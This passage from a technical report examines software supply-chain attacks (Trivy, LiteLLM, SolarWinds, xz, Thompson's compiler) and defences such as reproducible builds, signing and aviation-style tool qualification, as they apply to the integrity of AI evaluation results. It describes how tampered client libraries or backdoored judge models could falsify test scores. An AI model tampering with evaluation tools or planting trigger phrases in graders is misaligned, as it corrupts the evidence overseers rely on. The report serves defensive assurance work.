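The effects are harder to determine on developers' own computers. When the malicious program ran outside GitHub's automation, it installed a second program that regularly checked a server for further code to run. Aqua Security reports that the server was supplying code by 22 March. Analysing version 0.69.4 can't establish what an infected computer ran afterwards, so every result the computer produced between the infection and a clean reinstallation is open to doubt.

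Stolen credentials also put machines that never ran Trivy at risk. An attacker with a team's cloud keys could alter its question files, model weights or stored logs days later. Replacing the keys prevents further changes but doesn't undo earlier ones, so the team should compare those files with digests it recorded before 19 March and stored where the stolen keys gave no access. A stolen publishing key also puts other people's tests at risk. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) traces the malicious releases of LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models, to a build pipeline that had automatically installed the compromised Trivy.

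## A malicious release from the official pipeline: LiteLLM, 2026

The malicious LiteLLM releases that resulted from the Trivy attack reached PyPI in March 2026. In October an unidentified attacker published another through LiteLLM's own release process, which built and signed it like any other version. Both attacks are more directly relevant to AI evaluations than those on Codecov and Trivy, because LiteLLM can be part of an evaluation and handle every question and reply.

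### Between the harness and the model

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call more than 100 AI services in OpenAI's format (Park, 2026, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a Korean-language account of the October attack). It also comes as a *proxy*, a server that forwards a team's requests and stores the team's keys for each model provider. An evaluation can use either form as its model client library, so an evaluator can write a test once and run it on models from several companies.

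Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* lists Opik, the company's tool for testing and monitoring AI applications, among the packages that depend directly on LiteLLM. Other tools may install it indirectly, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the March attack warns people who got the library through another package, such as an agent framework. Evaluators can check whether their harness uses LiteLLM by listing the packages installed on the test machine.

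A tampered client library could send the questions to a weaker model, add an instruction to refuse, cut replies short, or return errors on hacking tasks only. Rescoring the saved transcripts wouldn't reveal this, because they contain only what the library returned. Comparing the transcripts with the model provider's records might reveal the tampering, if the provider keeps and shares them.

LiteLLM also normally rewrites requests, because each provider expects a slightly different format. LiteLLM (2026) describes a bug in July that moved some instructions to a different part of each request when customers used Anthropic's coding agent through Amazon's cloud. The replies were still correct, but the provider could reuse much less work from earlier requests, and the affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. The only symptoms were the higher bill and the lower rate of reuse, and a malicious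 edit that added no cost would have produced neither.

The malicious code in both 2026 attacks stole passwords and keys. It ran where it could have changed results, though nobody is known to have altered a test score in either attack. The code used in the October attack could also download more code later.

### March: an upload from outside the project

On 24 March, attackers used stolen access to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* gives 10:39 UTC as the time of the first upload and says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says they were available for about three hours, until 13:38 UTC. An evaluator deciding which test runs to distrust should use the longer window.

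According to Willison (2026), Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads of the two malicious versions in 46 minutes. Hnyk also found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM did not pin versions in a way that would have excluded them. Users of LiteLLM's official proxy image, which did pin its dependencies, were unaffected.

The source code on GitHub was clean throughout. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, points out that an audit of the repository alone would have found nothing wrong. The attackers had bypassed the repository and put the malicious code only in the packages, so comparing the two would have exposed it. A rule that refused any package without a tagged source release would also have rejected both versions, unless the attackers had created matching tags. Python's standard installer, pip, applies no such rule.

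A missing attestation would probably not have stood out, because users had little reason to expect one. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing and began signing its container images only after this attack, so its earlier genuine releases probably had no attestations either.

### October: a release from inside it

The October attacker got past the new defences by using LiteLLM's own accounts. The company's definitive report, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), begins on 27 May, when someone at the company committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to a system that LiteLLM used for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

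On 10 October the attacker used that key to enter the agent system and found a GitHub access token. The agents needed a token to propose code changes, but LiteLLM had given them one from the account of its GitHub organisation's owner instead of a limited one. This gave the attacker control of every repository. GitHub issues this kind of token after the user has passed two-factor login and does not ask for a second factor again before sensitive changes. The attacker then ran workflows in internal repositories to collect more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights.

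LiteLLM kept its release instructions in a separate repository from its code. The attacker first tried to change these instructions through the normal approval process, so that they would fetch the code from a different repository. Strict approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the protections and pushed it directly. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the change replaced the real source, `BerriAI/litellm`, with `Berri-AI/litellm`.

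A release still needed someone to start it and someone to approve it. Normally the approval came from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week the company had relaxed this rule to speed up bug fixes, so any two engineers could release a version. The attacker started the release with one engineer's stolen token and approved it with another's. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the device rule anyway, and they think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to attract less attention in the audit logs.

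The table combines the times that The Hacker News and Park give for 21 October.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the protections and changes the source |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the container images |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting the records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
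| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the version |
| 13:51 | Exposure ends on GitHub's container registry |
| 14:20 | Exposure ends on Docker Hub |

The malicious version was therefore on PyPI for an hour and 43 minutes. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Park cautions that this figure includes downloads by mirrors and automated caches, so it is not the number of infected machines. Users of the official proxy image had been safe in March, but in October the images themselves were malicious, and the tags `latest` and `main-stable` both pointed to them.

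### Code that ran in every Python program

Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found three files added to the folder where Python keeps its installed packages. Python loads two of them whenever it starts, even for a program that never uses LiteLLM. On a test machine where the harness, scorer and log writer shared one Python installation, the malicious code would have run alongside all of them.

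One of the files also installed a program that contacted a server every hour and ran any code it downloaded from there. Any result that an infected computer produced before a clean reinstallation is therefore open to doubt, as with the developers' computers infected through Trivy.

This design also complicates checks after installation. Pip is a Python program, so starting it ran the malicious code, and LiteLLM told affected users to delete the files before using pip to install a clean version. A digest checker written in Python would have had the same problem. An evaluator should compare digests before installing a package, or from a separate machine.

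### Would a stricter policy have rejected it?

After the March attack, LiteLLM announced that it was adding SLSA build provenance to its pipeline so that users could verify that releases came from the company. It is unclear from the accounts consulted whether version 1.107.0 carried a provenance record or, if it did, which source the record named, so it is also unclear whether a policy naming the expected source would have rejected the release.

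Whether a check of the provenance record would have rejected the release depends on what the record treated as the source. If it listed the code that the build fetched, it would have contained `Berri-AI/litellm`, and software comparing that with the expected name would have rejected the release because of the hyphen, which a person glancing at the record might well have missed. If it listed only the repository whose instructions the build service ran, it would have named LiteLLM's real release repository. A policy that required only that repository would have accepted the malicious version. A policy that also required an approved commit of the release instructions would have rejected it, because the attacker had just changed them.

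The attacker began deleting the pipeline's own records 14 minutes after the release, so a trustworthy record would have been especially useful. Entries in a public transparency log would have survived.

Comparing the package with the public code did expose the attack. Singh compared every file in the source package for 1.107.0 with the project's history on GitHub. Except for five edited files, the package matched a commit made after its release tag, not the tag itself. One of the edited files had a new line that set the build tool to include a folder called `cook`. No public commit to the real repository contains that line.

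However, a policy that required an exact match would also have rejected genuine releases. The other four edited files each had a harmless extra line, and Singh found the same edits in the legitimate version 1.106.2. LiteLLM's release notes for an earlier version, *v1.99.0*, state that the PyPI package and the container image came from different commits but should work the same way. Evaluators would need a list of permitted differences, which would not have included the malicious line.

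| Check | March: 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | October: 1.107.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a release tag on GitHub | Probably no tag, since the upload bypassed GitHub | Tag exists |
| Check that the official pipeline published the package | Fail, but earlier releases may have failed too | Pass |
| Read the source on GitHub | Nothing suspicious | Nothing suspicious |
| Compare the package with the source on GitHub | Mismatch | Mismatch, but genuine releases also differ slightly |
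| Accept only a digest approved before the attack | Rejected | Rejected |

Only the check in the last row would have worked both times without anyone having to judge what counts as suspicious. An evaluator could still approve a malicious release when moving to a newer version, but waiting before approval reduces that risk. PyPI removed the malicious versions within hours in both cases, so a team that never approved a release less than a week old would have avoided all three. Waiting also delays security fixes, and it works only if somebody else discovers the attack in time, which took Codecov's customers two months.

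### Who was using the account?

Suppose a safety case cites a test run with version 1.107.0, and the evaluator's evidence for the library's integrity is that LiteLLM's pipeline signed it. The signature is genuine and shows that the release went through the official process, which required two engineers' accounts. It doesn't show that the engineers themselves were using those accounts. The description on a defeater card might read, "Unless someone else controlled the accounts that approved the release."

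This doubt undermines the test result without rebutting the safety claim, and a second signature from the same pipeline does not remove it. A rule requiring two approvers may not help either, because one theft can expose both. As an invented example, suppose that each engineer's account has a 1% chance of being under an attacker's control on the day of a release. If the thefts are independent, the chance that the attacker controls both accounts is one in 10,000. If instead half of each engineer's risk comes from a stolen owner's token that exposes both accounts, the chance is at least one in 200, or 50 times as high. In October, the two engineers' tokens came from the same break-in.

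The owner's token also let the attacker change the release rules. The physical device in LiteLLM's office would have hindered someone holding only the engineers' tokens, but not someone who could delete the requirement. A two-person rule protects a release only as well as the publisher protects the account that can switch the rule off, and an evaluator outside the company can't see who is able to do that.

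LiteLLM has since switched from a stored key to keyless signing for its container images, starting with a development version in November. That change alone wouldn't have stopped the October attacker, who controlled the release workflow.

An evaluator can avoid relying on the approvers by reviewing the package independently and pinning its digest, or by building the library from reviewed source. If the evaluator also publishes the software, as with an in-house scorer, the same doubt applies to the evaluator's own accounts.

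### DiVerify: evidence about how the signing happened

Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias (2024), in *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing*, propose a system called DiVerify for this kind of doubt. They object that current signatures are evidence of who signed but not of the conditions under which the signing took place. An attacker can therefore obtain a valid signature by stealing a signer's credentials, by taking over the login provider, or by tampering with the signing program. (They cite Codecov for tampering with a signing program, which is an odd choice, since the attacker there edited a stored script.)

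DiVerify requires several independent *scope providers* to make claims about the signer. One might be an ordinary login service, and another a hardware security key that proves the signer has the key at hand. Each claim must be tied to a random value created for that signing session, so that an attacker can't combine a login captured last week with a hardware check made today. Two accounts that share a recovery email address would not count as independent, because whoever controls the email can take over both.

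DiVerify also needs evidence about the signing program. This comes from a separate component that the program can't control, because an altered program could report the digest of the genuine one. In the simplest version, another process computes the program's digest, and users have to trust the publisher to run that process properly. A stronger version uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a computer that can prove to outsiders which code it loaded. DiVerify binds the identity claims, this evidence and the signing key into one proof, which the user's software checks against a policy before accepting the package.

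The scheme's computing overhead is small. Okafor and colleagues report that signing takes less than 400 milliseconds and adds less than 1.6% to the size of an average PyPI package. They also prove that the scheme is sound as long as an attacker has not compromised all the independent providers at once and the component that checks the signing program works correctly. Running the scheme is likely to be the greater burden, because publishers have to set up the providers and the separate component, and users have to write and maintain a policy for each publisher.

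Against the October attacker, DiVerify's most useful feature would have been that the person who checks the package holds the policy. LiteLLM's device rule was a setting in its own systems, so the owner's token was enough to remove it. With a policy that required proof from an engineer's hardware key, an evaluator's machine would have refused the release even if the attacker had deleted every rule on GitHub. If the policy had accepted two GitHub logins instead, the stolen tokens might have satisfied it.

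The evidence about the signing program would probably not have helped, because nothing in Jensen and Wang's account suggests that the attacker altered that program. It signed the files the pipeline gave it. An honest engineer with a hardware key could also approve a release without noticing that its source had changed, so the policy would still have to name the source and the approved commit.

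## Attacks on the build: Thompson's compiler, SolarWinds and reproducible builds

An evaluator's policy may name the approved commit, but the test machine runs a program that build tools made from that commit. Rebuilding the scorer described on the invented defeater card would have shown whether the package matched the reviewed source, but only if the build tools were sound. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained how a build tool could be unsound even though every line of source code looked clean.

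### Thompson's compiler

A *compiler* translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. It is itself a program, and programmers often compile a new version with the previous one. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, built an attack on this practice:

1. Write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. It can carry any amount of extra text, which it also copies.
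2. Notice that a compiled compiler can hold information that its source no longer contains. In the C language, `\v` stands for a character with the number 11. A programmer adding `\v` to the compiler must first write the number. Once the new compiler is installed, the programmer can replace 11 with `\v` in the source, and each later compiler gets the number from the one that compiled it.
3. Pass on harmful code in the same way. Thompson's altered compiler recognised two programs. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that worked for any user. When it compiled the compiler, it inserted both alterations again, using the self-copying method from step 1. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the source.

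Reviewers who read the source of the login program and the compiler would find nothing wrong, yet recompiling both from that source would restore the backdoor. Thompson concluded that no amount of source review will "protect you from using untrusted code". He also said that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself, which would rule out nearly all software. Evaluators need only the narrower conclusion that source review must be accompanied by separate evidence that the running program was built from that source and behaves as the source specifies.

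The attack takes very little code. Thompson's original consisted of 99 lines and a 20-line script. Russ Cox, a programmer who worked on the Go language, got it from Thompson and ran it in an emulator, as he describes in research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). The altered compiler was 12,918 bytes and the clean one 10,724, so anyone with a trustworthy record of the clean compiler's size could have spotted the change. Thompson let another group copy an altered compiler, and they noticed something was wrong because a bug made it grow each time it compiled itself.

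Most evaluation software is written in Python, which usually runs through an *interpreter* instead of being compiled in advance. Thompson's method still applies, because it works with any program that handles other programs. An altered interpreter could recognise the line where a scorer compares two flags and report that they differ, and nobody would find the fault by reading the scorer's code.

In 2015, attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit version of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* cites an estimate by the security company FireEye that the counterfeit had added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps. The attack worked without Thompson's self-copying step.

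### SolarWinds, 2020

The attackers who broke into SolarWinds, a Texas software company, changed the code being compiled rather than the compiler itself. US government agencies widely used the company's Orion software to monitor their networks. The dates below come from *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

| Date | Event |
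|---|---|
| As early as January 2019 | Attackers enter SolarWinds' network and later insert test code into Orion |
| February 2020 | They start adding malicious code to a file that goes into Orion updates |
| Late March to early June 2020 | Customers can download the altered updates |
| November 2020 | A security company finds evidence of the campaign |
| December 2020 | The company makes it public |

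The US government attributed the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. (An earlier account, GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), dated the start to September 2019. The January date comes from SolarWinds' chief executive.)

CrowdStrike, one of the companies that investigated the attack, describes in *SUNSPOT* a malicious tool in SolarWinds' build environment that inserted the backdoor. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the tool restored the original source code as soon as the build program finished and had safeguards to keep the build from failing. A failed build would have given the developers a reason to investigate. According to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, SolarWinds then signed the altered file with its genuine certificate.

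SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an altered update and that the attackers compromised fewer than 100. A National Security Council official told GAO that nine federal agencies were among the victims.

Waiting a week before approving a new version would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases, but not the SolarWinds backdoor. The altered SolarWinds updates were available for more than two months, and the backdoor did nothing for about two weeks after installation, so the program would have looked normal in a short trial on a spare machine.

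### Rebuilding the program and comparing digests

A *reproducible build* produces identical bytes whenever someone builds the same source in the same specified environment. Independent parties can therefore repeat the build and compare digests. If Orion's build had been reproducible, a clean machine would have produced a different file from the one SolarWinds signed. Customers couldn't have made this comparison themselves, because Orion is commercial software and they didn't have the source.

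If five organisations rebuild a program, an attacker has to corrupt the publisher's build and all five rebuilds in the same way to avoid a mismatch. A mismatch doesn't show which copy is wrong, so somebody has to investigate, and people will do that only if false alarms are rare.

Debian, a major Linux distribution, has come close to that. It runs a service that monitors its official packages and tries to rebuild them (Reproducible Builds, 2026). In May 2026 the service had reproduced 98.3% of the architecture-independent packages planned for Debian 14, with 23,371 successes and 414 failures (Sibaud, 2026). These packages contain no instructions for a particular type of processor, so the figure leaves out most compiled programs, where a bad compiler could do the most harm. For the previous version on ordinary PC processors, van Baal-Ilić put the figure at over 95% in 2025. Other collections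 have lower rates, such as IzzyOnDroid, a repository of Android apps, which reached 66.7% in June 2026 (Reproducible Builds, 2026).

Debian's release team now also blocks new packages that the service can't reproduce, and existing ones that have stopped being reproducible, according to the announcement quoted on longform.social. Debian allows exceptions if a package's maintainers explain why they can't fix the problem, according to a message to developers (Debian, 2026).

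Most mismatches have innocent causes. Build tools often write the current time, the folder or the user's name into the program. Cox compiled the same altered compiler from files called `cc.c` and `ccevil.c`, and the results differed only because each contained the name of its source file. Random values inside the build tools and the order in which a computer lists files are other common causes. Developers can usually fix these problems by sorting the files and taking the date from the source code instead of the clock.

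Reproducible builds are less developed for Python, the language of most evaluation software. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, writes that Python packaging has no defined way to do them, though he thinks one could work without any effort from publishers. He adds that a record of the build tools would be useful even if a rebuilt package didn't match the original exactly, because users could check whether a tool later known to be compromised had built their package. For now, an evaluator may have to work out the tool versions by trial and error to reproduce a build. If a package consists only of Python source files, comparing each file with the repository is usually easier.

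The number of packages is another obstacle. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 open-source projects that together could make up an AI system. These depended on 11,508 packages, with about 392 million lines of code in total. Even at the failure rate of Debian's architecture-independent packages, about 200 would not match when rebuilt, and somebody would have to explain each mismatch. An evaluation team should start with the few components that can change a score directly, such as the scorer and the model client library.

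### Checking the compiler

Five matching rebuilds don't help if all five organisations used the same altered compiler, because each would get the same backdoored program.

*Bootstrappable builds* avoid relying on a ready-made compiler. They start from a seed, a program small enough for people to check by hand. The seed is used to build a slightly more capable tool, and the process continues until it produces a full modern compiler. In *Trusting trust*, the defence company Helsing describes a chain that starts from a seed of 256 bytes. The method relies on people having read the seed and the source of every later stage correctly, and on the computer running the chain not interfering. Helsing runs its chain under Nix, a build manager built with an ordinary compiler, and rebuilds Nix with the new tools at the end.

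Go uses an older version of the idea. Each Go compiler can be built with an earlier release, back to version 1.4, which is written in C. Cox argues on research!rsc that this leaves no place in the cycle for a backdoor that exists only in the compiled program. That holds for Go's own compilers, but version 1.4 still needs a C compiler, which could itself contain such a backdoor.

*Diverse double-compiling*, which David A. Wheeler developed from an idea by Henry Spencer, tests a compiler against a different one. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *s* its published source and *T* a compiler from another supplier. If *c*(*s*, *K*) is the program that compiler *K* makes from *s*, the test is

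$$X = c(s, T), \qquad Y = c(s, X), \qquad Y \overset{?}{=} A$$

*X* and *A* will normally contain different bytes, because different compilers made them. But if *A* came from *s*, they should behave the same way and produce the same bytes when they compile *s*. In the simplest case, where *A* was built by compiling *s* with an earlier copy of itself, *Y* should be identical to *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's alterations, *Y* will differ from it, because *A* had no part in making *Y*.

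The test assumes that *T* can compile *s* correctly and contains no hidden code that affects the result. The compiler described by *s* must also give the same output every time, and the machine and comparison program must be sound. Wheeler proved formally that the method works under his stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC, a widely used C compiler, and a deliberately corrupted compiler, which the test exposed. *T* can be slow and limited. The defender can also choose it after the attack, so an attacker can't know in advance which compilers to corrupt.

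GNU Mes developers applied the method to their small C compiler, which is used in bootstrapping, on three Linux distributions and got identical bytes each time. Wheeler considers the added confidence limited, because all three distributions used versions of GCC and shared other components. A match means reviewers can look for harmful code in the source instead of in machine instructions, but he stresses that it doesn't show the compiler is harmless.

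### xz: when the source package is the problem

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for about two years, become a maintainer, and put a backdoor into versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

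The backdoor's compiled code was in the public repository, disguised as test data, but the script that activated it during a build was only in the source package published with each release. Linux distributions commonly build from such packages, so their own builds included the backdoor.

| Check on the malicious versions | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Rebuild from the released source package in the same environment | Match, because every builder gets the backdoor |
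| Test the compiler by diverse double-compiling | Nothing wrong, because the compiler was sound |
| Build from the public repository | A library without the active backdoor, which differs from the release |
| Compare the source package with the repository | Mismatch, but such packages normally contain extra generated files |

The script also activated the backdoor only on certain Linux systems and only during the kind of build that distributions use to make their packages. Reproducible builds require everyone to use the same environment, so a faithful rebuild would have met these conditions too. Building in a different environment might have produced a clean library, but its bytes would also have differed for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

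An evaluator should therefore rebuild from the repository commit that reviewers approved, and ask the publisher to explain any file that appears only in the release. The disguised test data is harder to deal with, because evaluation repositories contain many files that nobody reads closely, such as compressed question sets and saved transcripts. Reviewers can at least check which of these files the build scripts open.

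### Scorers that are trained models

Many tests have no flag to match, so evaluators use a language model to grade the replies. This *judge model* is part of the scorer, but nobody can rebuild it to check where it came from.

Training a model twice from the same code and data normally gives different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus attribute this partly to the order in which processors do their calculations. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so in a common number format (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such differences build up over millions of training steps. If a second training run produces weights with a different digest, the mismatch is therefore not evidence of tampering.

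The digest of a judge's weights still identifies the file, so an evaluator can tell whether the same judge graded two runs. It does not show how the developer trained the judge. A signed training record could document this, but an attacker who controlled the training computers could obtain a valid record for a backdoored model. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that signing and provenance systems move trust from the model to whoever signs the record.

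They suggest checking the repeatable stages, such as preparing the data, by digest and relying on signed records only for the training. Other possibilities are to test whether repeated training runs give statistically similar results, or to use secure hardware to attest to the process. They caution that neither yet exists at the scale needed for the largest models.

A defeater card for a judge might read, "Unless the judge was trained to pass any reply that contains a certain phrase." Reading the judge's prompt and the surrounding code wouldn't reveal such training. Grading the saved replies again with a judge from another developer would help, but comparing grades is less conclusive than comparing digests. Suppose two judges grade 400 replies and disagree on 20. If that is a normal amount of disagreement, four grades changed by a hidden phrase won't stand out. People would have to read all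 20 replies, and they would still miss any that both judges graded wrongly. Two judges trained to imitate the same older model may well share its faults.

A judge that runs on a company's servers is even harder to verify, because evaluators don't have its weights and the company may change the model. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's score at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Evaluators can detect some changes by having the judge grade a fixed set of replies with known grades before and after each run. This check would miss a hidden trigger phrase unless one of those replies contained it.

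### Who checks the checker?

Every check so far relies on something else that people have to trust. Evron (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a mailing-list discussion of Wheeler's work, objected that this chain could go on forever, and that at some point people take something on blind faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" can be defined broadly enough to include many of the other components, so diverse double-compiling can cover them too.

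Hardware is harder to test this way. Thompson warned that a well-hidden fault in a processor's built-in code would be almost impossible to detect. Comparing two files takes seconds, but there is no similarly simple way to show that two chips are identical. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a way to sabotage a processor that, according to Wheeler, a single employee at a chip factory could carry out.

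Wheeler argues more broadly that everyone has to trust other people, and that the real problem is being unable to verify independently what one trusts. Each separate route to the same result is one more thing an attacker must corrupt, which reduces doubt but never eliminates it. As with two testing tools, a second route adds less if it shares a component with the first.

How thoroughly a developer should check its compilers and chips depends on which attacks are plausible. None of the attackers in the Codecov, Trivy, LiteLLM, SolarWinds and xz cases tampered with the compiler, and Cox remarks on research!rsc that nobody needs Thompson's backdoor when there are far easier attacks. A team that hasn't recorded its scorer's digest should do that before it considers attacks on processors. Once independent parties have rebuilt the scorer, and a separately written program has graded the same transcripts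 on a different type of processor, a developer could reasonably accept the residual doubt about compilers and chips.

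## When aviation requires a verification tool to be qualified

Aircraft makers also use programs to check other programs. DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, sets out which of these tools need checking themselves, and its companion DO-330 describes the checks. The US standards body RTCA published both in 2011. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts them as one way, though not the only way, to show that software meets the FAA's regulations.

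### The rule on unchecked output

*Qualification* is the process that lets a developer rely on a tool's result when seeking approval for a particular aircraft system. The developer must qualify a tool that replaces, reduces or automates an activity the standard requires, unless somebody verifies the tool's output. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper from an industry user group, a tool needs no qualification if the developer doesn't use it to meet any of the standard's objectives, or if somebody independently checks what it produces. If the tool looks for errors, that check must also cover the work the tool took over, so reading its report is not enough.

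If no exemption applies, the developer decides which of three criteria fits the tool:

- **Criterion 1:** The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error. One example is a program that turns diagrams into source code.
- **Criterion 2:** The tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the developer also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing other work.
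- **Criterion 3:** The tool could miss an error, but the developer uses its result only for the check it performs. One example is a program that compares source code with a coding standard.

*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains why criterion 2 can be stricter than criterion 3. DO-178C relies on several successive checks to catch errors, so a developer who drops one because of a tool's result is relying more heavily on the tool.

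The criterion and the criticality of the aircraft's software together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). Software is at Level A if a malfunction could contribute to a catastrophic failure of the aircraft. Level E software has no objectives to meet, so its tools need no qualification. The FAA's circular gives the other combinations:

| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
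|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: could miss an error, and justifies dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: could only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the most demanding, with 76 objectives, while TQL-5 has 14. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, most tools are TQL-5.

### What the developer has to show

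Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, rewrote both standards as structured arguments. At TQL-5, the developer has to:

1. state the tool's operational requirements, meaning what it must do in this project, in enough detail to test;
2. install the tool correctly in the environment where the project will use it;
3. test the installed tool against those requirements, and confirm that it meets the project's needs;
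4. identify versions unambiguously and use only authorised releases;
5. examine the tool's known problems for any that would break the requirements;
6. have independent reviewers confirm that the work followed the approved plans.

None of this requires information about how the supplier built the tool, but qualification at TQL-4 and above does. At those levels, the supplier or the developer must describe everything the tool can do, show that it works as described, and control changes to it.

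The standard also limits how far the checking goes. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) explains that the programs used to build or test a tool may also need qualification if the tool is at TQL-1 to TQL-4, but not if it is at TQL-5. This rule keeps the chain of checks from continuing indefinitely, even though some doubt may remain.

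### Is the installed tool still the qualified one?

These requirements guard well against accidental mix-ups. A team that tests the installed copy and uses only authorised releases should notice if a machine still has last month's version. But none of the TQL-5 objectives that Holloway and Graydon describe concerns deliberate alteration. The team may use the tool long after testing it, and if somebody replaced the program but kept its version label, the paperwork would still look correct. The tests could also miss a change that stayed inactive while they ran.

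The evidence has a similar weakness. Every branch of Holloway and Graydon's argument for DO-178C ends in documents such as test results. Holloway and Graydon had to assume that these documents are unambiguous, complete, verifiable, consistent, modifiable and traceable, because the guidance is inconsistent about how to demonstrate these six qualities. The standard's list of qualities doesn't include being unaltered since the test.

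Aircraft projects typically leave their compilers unqualified, because testing the finished program also tests what the compiler produced. Those tests would expose many compiler bugs, but probably not a backdoor like Thompson's, which responds only to a secret password. (At Level A, developers must also verify any compiled code that they can't trace to the source, which might reveal one.)

Aviation deals with security in a separate standard, DO-326A, which Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues list alongside DO-178C in *CLARISSA*. Qualifying a tool under DO-330 is therefore not evidence that the tool is safe from attackers. In its circular, the FAA asks developers to protect software loaded onto installed aircraft equipment against corruption and partial loading. It also asks them to make the software's part number checkable after loading, although a part number is only a label, like the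 "1.4" on the defeater card. The circular's section on tools has no equivalent to either request.

An evaluator who borrows aviation's rules should therefore add the digest comparison from the defeater card, using a digest recorded during the qualification tests.

### Classifying an AI benchmark scorer

Aviation's rules don't apply to AI evaluations, so this example is only an illustration. It uses the invented scorer that reported 3 solved exercises out of 40, and treats the model as Level A because a cyberattack on critical national infrastructure could be catastrophic.

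If a person searches all 40 transcripts for the correct flags without relying on the scorer's grades, the scorer needs no qualification, because the person has repeated everything it does. Checking only the three reported successes would not be enough, because the safety claim depends on the 37 reported failures. If the scorer had wrongly rejected ten correct flags, this check would not reveal the error.

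If nobody rechecks the grades, the level depends on how the developer uses them:

| Use of the scorer | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A person regrades all 40 transcripts | 3 | No qualification needed |
| Nobody rechecks, and the score supports only the claim about these exercises | 3 | TQL-5 |
| Nobody rechecks, and the developer cites the low score as a reason to skip a test by human experts | 2 | TQL-4 |
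| Nobody rechecks, and the developer also uses the grades to train the model | 1 | TQL-1 |

The training example fits the analogy only loosely, because grades don't become part of the model. But wrong grades would affect the model's weights, so the scorer could introduce a fault as well as miss one.

The qualification level required for the scorer changes from TQL-5 to TQL-4 if the developer decides that the low score makes the expert test unnecessary, even if the scorer itself is unchanged. If the scorer's supplier can't provide the evidence for TQL-4, Pothon explains that under aviation's rules the developer may qualify the tool at TQL-5 instead and claim credit only for the check it performs. Here, that means keeping the expert test.

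To reach TQL-5, the team would write down which forms of a flag count as correct, such as one with extra spaces. It would then run the installed scorer on transcripts whose correct grades it already knew. This test could have caught the over-strict matching rule on RedSage-Bench. But the test would cover only the scorer, so the team would have to classify the model client library and the log writer separately.

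A judge model would be harder to qualify. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) says the developer's plan should cover how to keep the tool deterministic, so that the same input gives the same output. Evaluators can usually make a judge's grades more consistent by adjusting its settings, but a judge on a company's servers may still change.

### What AI assurance can take from aircraft practice

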